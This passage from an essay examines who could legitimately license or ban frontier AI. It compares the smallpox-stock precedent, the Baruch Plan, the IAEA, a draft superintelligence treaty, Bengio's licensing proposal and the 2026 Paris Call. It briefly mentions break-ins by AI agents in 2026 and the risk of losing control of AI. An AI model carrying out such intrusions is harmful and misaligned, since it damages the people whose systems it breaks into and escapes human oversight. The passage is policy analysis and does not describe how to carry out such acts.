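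Suppose, with invented numbers, that keeping the virus causes an average of 100 deaths a year from accidents, and that the resulting drugs save an average of 300 people a year from attacks. If everyone shared the danger and the drugs equally, keeping the virus would reduce each person's chance of dying. It would be hard to say whom the Assembly had wronged by permitting it, even though nobody had asked for each person's consent. Now suppose that only rich countries get the drugs. Everyone else would face a greater danger for the benefit of people who were already safer, and a majority vote in the Assembly would not make that fair.

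The Assembly seems to have recognized this problem, since in 2002 it asked WHO's director-general to make the benefits of the research available to all members. But the vaccines that rich countries stockpiled against smallpox and later used against mpox have been poorly shared. The Democratic Republic of the Congo, which has had some of the worst mpox outbreaks, received its first doses in September 2024, more than two years after the United States and European countries started using theirs.

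When an activity endangers only those who choose it, forbidding it should be presumed to need more legitimacy than permitting it, because a ban stops people from doing what they want while a permission leaves them alone. A defender of scientific freedom might apply the same presumption to smallpox research, but it is much weaker there, since nobody's freedom to do research includes a right to endanger strangers. It still counts against a ban that is broader than the danger requires.

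It also matters that a government can lift a ban on research, but nobody can undo a pandemic. Destroying the virus stocks would once have been irreversible too, but since the horsepox experiment, scientists could probably recreate the virus. The case for keeping the stocks is therefore harder to defend now than it was in 1999.

Authorizing a risk therefore needs more legitimacy than forbidding it if the worst accident would be far worse than the losses from a ban, and if the people in danger would get little of the benefit. Where a ban would cause many deaths, the difference shrinks and may reverse. Frontier AI meets the first condition if human extinction is a serious possibility. The second is more disputable, because AI could bring better medicine and higher incomes to people in every country, though nobody has promised to share them.

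### What carries over to AI

The Assembly's permission was clearly defined, covering "existing stocks" of one virus in two buildings. A permit for frontier AI could likewise name the data centers of the small number of developers it depends on, but they keep building new systems, so a permit for one year's systems would have little bearing on the next year's. Smallpox is also much easier to confine to two places, because laboratories have no commercial reason to want it back, whereas many companies and governments want their own frontier AI.

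A greater difference is that government institutions hold the smallpox virus, while private companies own most frontier AI systems. WHO can therefore deal directly with the states responsible for the virus, but a UN body overseeing AI would have to go through the companies' home governments. No company's survival was at stake when WHO postponed the destruction of the virus. A UN body that refused to permit a training run could cost a developer billions of dollars, and the developer would lobby against a refusal.

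Compliance is hard to check for both smallpox virus and AI. Tucker pointed out that even if the two repositories destroyed all their stocks, nobody could rule out that someone had removed a vial beforehand, and a tiny sample can be grown into a large one. A copied AI model poses much the same problem, but a large data center is easier to find than a freezer, so supervision of AI would work best before and during training.

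Governments also agreed about how dangerous smallpox is. Iran and the United States disagreed over whether to keep the virus, but neither doubted that it could kill about a third of the people it infected. Governments disagree about whether AI poses a catastrophic danger at all. The World Health Assembly has not managed to set a final date for destroying the smallpox virus in the 27 years since it missed an earlier one, even though the hazard was agreed, the virus had few holders and there was almost no commercial interest in it.

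India's amendment, under which permission lapsed unless members renewed it, is probably the part most worth copying, because a developer under such a rule would have to persuade everyone else that the risk was still worth taking. Within three years, the Assembly replaced it with a permission that lasts until everyone agrees to end it, which leaves that decision with the developer's own government.

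## Proposals for an international body that could license or ban frontier AI

WHO supervises the smallpox stocks on terms that the two holders accepted. In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed much stronger control of nuclear technology. A world authority would own the dangerous parts of the technology, license the rest and punish violators, with no government able to veto the punishment. Most current proposals for AI either borrow from that plan or try to avoid the problems that made it fail.

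### The Baruch Plan

The General Assembly's first resolution, in January 1946, created a UN Atomic Energy Commission made up of the eleven states then on the Security Council plus Canada. On 14 June, the financier Bernard Baruch presented the American plan to the commission. *The Baruch Plan* (Atomic Archive, 1946), the text of his speech, proposed an International Atomic Development Authority that would own or manage every atomic activity "potentially dangerous to world security", starting with uranium. The authority would license and inspect less dangerous work, such as research reactors. It would also have the sole right to do research on atomic explosives, because Baruch thought it could recognize misuse only if it knew more than anyone else.

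Ownership would have made inspection much simpler. If only the Authority could lawfully run a uranium enrichment plant, any national plant would be a violation, and inspectors who found one would not have to work out what it was for.

Baruch wanted punishment to be swift and certain. "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements", he said, because a government that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within a year. The permanent members would keep their vetoes on everything else. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) noted that automatic punishment went much further than the Acheson–Lilienthal report, the American government study Baruch based his plan on.

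The order of the steps caused as much trouble as the veto. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only after the control system was working, so the Soviet Union would have to open its mines and plants while the Americans were still armed. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse. Smith described Gromyko's offer in *501.BC Atomic/6–2246*, an American diplomatic telegram, as a proposal to ban making and using atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks. On 1 July the United States tested a bomb at Bikini Atoll.

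The Soviet government argued that the United States and its allies had a majority at the UN, so an authority without a veto would in practice answer to Washington. This was a reasonable worry, but it doesn't fully explain the refusal. The Soviet Union was building its own bomb, and the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* indicates that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, may not have thought an agreement was possible or even desirable.

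On 30 December 1946, ten of the commission's twelve members voted for the plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. But the commission could only report to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union vetoed approval of its reports in June 1948. That November the General Assembly approved the plan by 40 votes to 6, with 4 abstentions, but its vote was not binding. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949.

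### The agency that states accepted

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began work in 1957, after President Eisenhower proposed a body to spread the peaceful uses of atomic energy. It owns no reactors and leaves licensing to national regulators. Its inspectors check that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons, but only where a state has agreed to inspection. The Non-Proliferation Treaty later obliged its members without nuclear weapons to accept inspection. The five states the treaty recognizes as nuclear-armed choose which of their civilian sites to offer for inspection.

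The International Atomic Energy Agency's 35-member board decides by vote, and no state has a veto. If the board finds a violation, it reports the state to the Security Council, where any permanent member can veto action. The board reported North Korea in February 2003, but the Council imposed broad sanctions only after North Korea tested a nuclear bomb in October 2006.

The IAEA exists because it required much less of the great powers than the Baruch Plan did. People who want "an IAEA for AI" should therefore specify which of its powers they mean. An agency with the IAEA's powers could inspect data centers in countries that agreed to inspections, but it could not stop an American or Chinese training run.

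### What the UN's advisers recommended

In 2023 António Guterres supported an AI agency modeled on the IAEA. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) noted his support when it proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development. Guterres also convened a 39-member High-level Advisory Body on AI. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (September 2024), did not recommend an agency, but it did recommend the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue that the Assembly later created, along with an exchange on standards, a fund and a small UN office.

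The advisers preferred a light network that could start sooner to a large new institution, for two main reasons. They did not know whether the optimists or the pessimists about AI were right, and they expected a large institution to be hard to build. But they added that if the risks became more serious and more concentrated, states might need an institution that could monitor, verify and enforce.

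This was sensible advice in 2024, and the condition was its most useful part. The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 and the UN panel's warning of catastrophe suggest that the risks have become more serious. They are also concentrated in a few companies. But the advisers did not say how serious the risks had to be or who would decide when an agency was needed, so a government that opposes one can always say it isn't needed yet.

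### A treaty to stop superintelligence

The most detailed current proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organization that expects superintelligence built with anything like present methods to cause human extinction. The paper contains the full text of a treaty, with commentary on most articles.

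The treaty would ban training a model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer would need a permit. Anyone could train smaller models freely. The researchers would have preferred to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so they used computing power as a substitute.

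To let inspectors check compliance with the limits, each state would have 120 days to move any group of AI chips equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100s into registered sites that inspectors can visit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At full speed, they would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and about two years to perform 10²⁴, so a secret cluster small enough to escape the rule would be too slow to be much use. As with Baruch's shortcut, inspectors who found a larger unregistered cluster would not need to know what it was computing to establish a violation.

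A limit on computing power weakens as methods improve. The draft's commentary cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after four years a run of 10²⁴ operations could do what once took about 8 × 10²⁵. The draft therefore also bans some research on AI methods and encourages whistleblowers to report violations. This ban is probably the draft's most intrusive part, since it extends the restrictions from what companies may build to what scientists may investigate.

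An Executive Council, made up at first of the United States and China but able to add members, would appoint the director of a technical body and could veto the body's decisions. A permit for a mid-sized training run would need written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector at the site. A university in Nairobi with half a million dollars' worth of chips could therefore need American and Chinese approval for an experiment lasting little more than a week.

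Members could use "Protective Actions" against any state, inside or outside the treaty, that was trying to build superintelligence. These range from sanctions to sabotage and military strikes on data centers. The researchers concede that the political will for such a treaty does not exist. At the Security Council in September 2026, Kratsios argued against a "new global governance structure", as Borenstein and Peltz reported in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (2026).

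### Licenses, narrow bans and a smaller club

At the same Council meeting, Bengio proposed licensing AI the way governments license medicines, aircraft and nuclear plants. *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* puts the burden of proof on developers, who would have to show independent experts that a system was safe to train, and then safe to deploy. They would also have to carry liability insurance. An insurer might notice bad security before a regulator did, but insurance, like any compensation, would mainly help with smaller disasters.

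Bengio did not say who would issue the licenses. He told the Council that "Decisions that affect us all should be made by us all", which suggests a world body, but the comparison with aviation suggests national licensing. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, sets standards, while national authorities license the aircraft and pilots. Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a similar arrangement for AI in 2023. Their international organization would certify a country's system of regulation, not individual companies, and members would refuse imports that relied on AI from uncertified countries. This would leave licensing with authorities that have legal power over the developer, but a government might be lenient with a domestic company it favors.

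Amodei was more cautious about institutions but bolder about pace. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay from the same month, he wrote that developers must slow how fast they improve AI so that safety work can keep up. He also feared that not building AI would leave it in the hands of authoritarian powers. That fear may explain why he stressed verification so heavily before the Council, and why he wanted states to start with narrow agreements, as reported in *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban* (Stanciuc, 2026). His proposed ban on AI-made biological weapons would not address loss of control, but the habits of testing and checking it required might make a later agreement easier.

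The Paris Call of 9 November 2026 went ahead without signatures from the United States, China, Google or Meta. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom) and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. An earlier list in Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026) had six states, ten companies and four civil society groups. The text was open to new signatories. The nine states have about 340 million people, or 4% of the world's population.

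The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models, a public store of non-sensitive test results, and better information-sharing about incidents. Developers promised to have ways to shut a model down, including during training and internal use. This fills a gap left by the Assembly, which in 2024 asked states only to stop using dangerous systems. Governments promised whistleblowers a confidential channel and recognized that the law should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, even across borders.

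The Call's promise to comply strictly with safety standards covers only those that "competent national authorities" have set or recognized. For OpenAI and Anthropic, the main national authority is the American government, which did not sign and rejects mandatory licensing. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, the French safety group CeSIA complained that the Call lacks enforcement power. The Call contains no penalty, and its signatories agreed only to explore whether a new mechanism for cooperation would help.

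| | Draft treaty (2025) | Bengio's licensing | Amodei's narrow agreements | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who joins | Any state, led by the United States and China | All countries | All countries | Willing states, companies and groups |
| Who decides | The United States and China, by consensus | Independent experts assess safety; no licensing body named | States, by agreement | National authorities |
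| What it licenses or bans | Bans training above 10²⁴ operations; licenses it above 10²² | Licenses frontier AI | Bans AI-made biological weapons | Nothing |
| How anyone checks | Chip registers, inspectors, whistleblowers | Developers prove safety and report incidents | States verify one another's promises | Outside evaluation "where appropriate" |
| States outside | No large AI clusters; possible sabotage or attack | Not specified | Not specified | Can sign later |

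### Does members' consent make a treaty body legitimate?

A treaty seems to address consent better than a Security Council decision does, because a government can refuse to join. In many countries, parliament must also approve a treaty, which gives voters a little more influence.

AI endangers people whether or not their government has joined a treaty, so a treaty body that licensed a training run could accept the danger only on behalf of its member states. Suppose three of the four households below a quarry agree to let the owner blast under certain conditions, and the fourth refuses. A landslide would bury the fourth house too, and the other three can't accept that risk on its behalf.

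Defenders of a treaty can reply that outsiders would still be better off. Companies can now train whatever their own governments allow, so a body that refuses even a few dangerous runs reduces the danger to everyone, including people in non-member states. This argument strongly supports a ban, because states that agree to stop building something need no permission from outsiders, who have no right to make them continue. The argument is weaker for a license, because the body has still approved a particular risk to people who never agreed to it, even though it may have reduced the total danger. A treaty could partly address this by stating that a license takes away no outsider's right to complain or claim compensation. The license would then protect the developer only from the members' own penalties.

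Members' consent can also be weak. In the draft treaty, the Executive Council alone can amend the text, so the other members would be agreeing in advance to whatever the United States and China later decided. A state could withdraw, but it would have to give a year's notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters, and it could still face Protective Actions. States might also join mainly because they could not otherwise have advanced AI chips. Buchanan and Keohane's doubt about how freely small democracies join the WTO applies here.

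The practical argument for the draft treaty putting two states in charge is that a body with few decision-makers can act quickly. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer shows that a larger body can act quickly too. Its members can tighten limits on chemicals it already covers if two-thirds of those voting agree, including a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others. The decision binds even those who voted against it. In 1990, three years after signing, the members moved from halving the main chemicals to phasing them out. The protocol also bans trade in those chemicals with non-members, much as the draft treaty would cut off AI chips, but it gave poor countries ten extra years to comply and a fund to help them. Pressure on non-members is easier to defend if they can join on fair terms.

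### May a coalition act for everyone?

If no treaty wins broad agreement, the case for letting capable states act anyway is that stopping a mass poisoning does not require a unanimous vote. If the danger is extinction and most governments can do nothing about it, it would be strange to forbid the few that can from acting because another state disagrees. Buchanan and Keohane's standard gives this argument some support, because it does not require everyone's consent.

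There are respectable precedents. Twelve states wrote the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which bans military bases and nuclear explosions on a continent that belongs to nobody. The UN also claims some authority over non-members under Article 2(6) of its Charter, as far as peace and security require.

The strongest objection is that the most capable states are also the ones creating the danger. They would have every reason to judge other countries' projects more strictly than their own. In 2003 the United States and Britain led an invasion of Iraq to remove weapons of mass destruction that turned out not to exist. Evidence about a secret training run could easily be less reliable than evidence about chemical shells. A mistake could subject people in a state outside the coalition to an air raid that no one they elected helped approve.

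International law also weighs against using force to stop a state from training a model. The draft treaty relies on the right of self-defense in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that right applies "if an armed attack occurs", and training a model is not an armed attack on any ordinary reading. Members of a treaty cannot give one another permission to bomb a third state, because the Charter's ban on force prevails over other agreements. When Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 to prevent Iraq from building a nuclear weapon, the Security Council, including the United States, voted unanimously to condemn the raid.

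In a 2004 article, *The Preventive Use of Force*, Buchanan and Keohane proposed making preventive force more accountable by requiring states to present their evidence before acting and accept an impartial review afterwards, with penalties if their claims proved false. If the Security Council failed to act responsibly, states could take their case to a coalition of democracies. The draft treaty requires a public statement of reasons for each Protective Action, but the Executive Council conducts the review and decides by consensus, so the United States or China could block a finding against its own strike. A coalition of democracies would avoid that arrangement, but it would exclude China, and a limit on AI could hardly work without China.

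A better reply to the objection is to separate what a coalition does to its own members from what it does to others. Members can stop their own companies without outside permission. Within the limits of trade law, they can generally also refuse to sell advanced chips or to buy services from unlicensed developers, because other states have no general right to their chips or their business. These measures could achieve a great deal if the coalition included the states that make the chips. Attacking a foreign data center, however, requires the Security Council's authorization unless the law of self-defense applies.

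A coalition may act in everyone's interest without having a right to speak for everyone. Whether outsiders can join also matters. The Antarctic Treaty gives a vote to states that join and do substantial research in Antarctica, and India, Brazil and China all gained one in the 1980s. Malaysia, which had campaigned at the UN against the treaty, which it saw as a rich states' club, joined in 2011. The Paris Call is also open to new signatories, but the UN's advisers found in 2024 that 118 countries belonged to none of seven leading AI initiatives. Open membership does little for a government that can't afford the specialists it needs to take part.

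### A licensing body with too much power

Baruch wanted his proposed Atomic Development Authority to lead the world in atomic knowledge. An equivalent body for AI would have the world's most capable systems, and whoever controlled it might have little need to listen to governments. Even a body that built nothing would hold developers' secrets, know where the chips were, and decide who could compete. A government could use rules for tracking researchers to watch its critics.

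*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* replies that if someone builds a superintelligence that obeys its makers, between one and ten people might control it, with very little public oversight. A treaty that prevents this would reduce the concentration of power, even though it creates a powerful inspectorate. This argument is more convincing the closer superintelligence is. The inspectorate is clearly the smaller danger if superintelligence is a few years away, but if it is fifty years away, people would live under the inspectorate for decades to prevent something that was not about to happen.

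The draft contains some useful limits. Inspectors may not carry data away from a site, and governments may not access models that other parties trained unless the owner agrees. The director may change a threshold in an emergency, but the change ends after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it. The technical body would not run its own frontier project, which avoids the worst feature of Baruch's design.

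Licensing could also protect the companies already in the lead, which can most easily afford the safety tests, lawyers and insurance. Amodei acknowledged in his essay that Anthropic's support for regulation gets it accused of "regulatory capture", or bending the rules to suit the company. A safety rule can be necessary and still help the company that asked for it, so the accusation doesn't show that the rules are bad.

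A ban could protect incumbents even more than licensing would. By the middle of 2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the draft treaty's limit. The treaty would let people keep using these models but forbid anyone from training new ones of that size. Many of the existing models are free to download, which would limit this advantage, but the owners of the best closed models would have a legal monopoly. The treaty could tax the resulting profits or require the owners to offer access at a regulated price, but the current draft does neither.

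Other safeguards are familiar from national regulators. The people who set the standards should not also decide on individual licenses, and nobody who owns shares in a developer should do either job. A company that is refused a license should be able to appeal, and so should people who think a license exposes them to too much danger. Small developers could pay lower fees, or none. The licensing body could publish the reasons for its decisions, leaving out details that would help an attacker.

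An expiry date would stop the body from continuing after the danger had passed, but if renewal required consensus, any one member could block it, the same problem the veto creates for a Security Council ban. A voting rule like the Montreal Protocol's would work better. If renewal required two thirds of the members, including a majority of the states that host frontier developers and a majority of those that don't, neither the United States nor China could end the controls alone, and the host states could not extend them just to shut out competitors.
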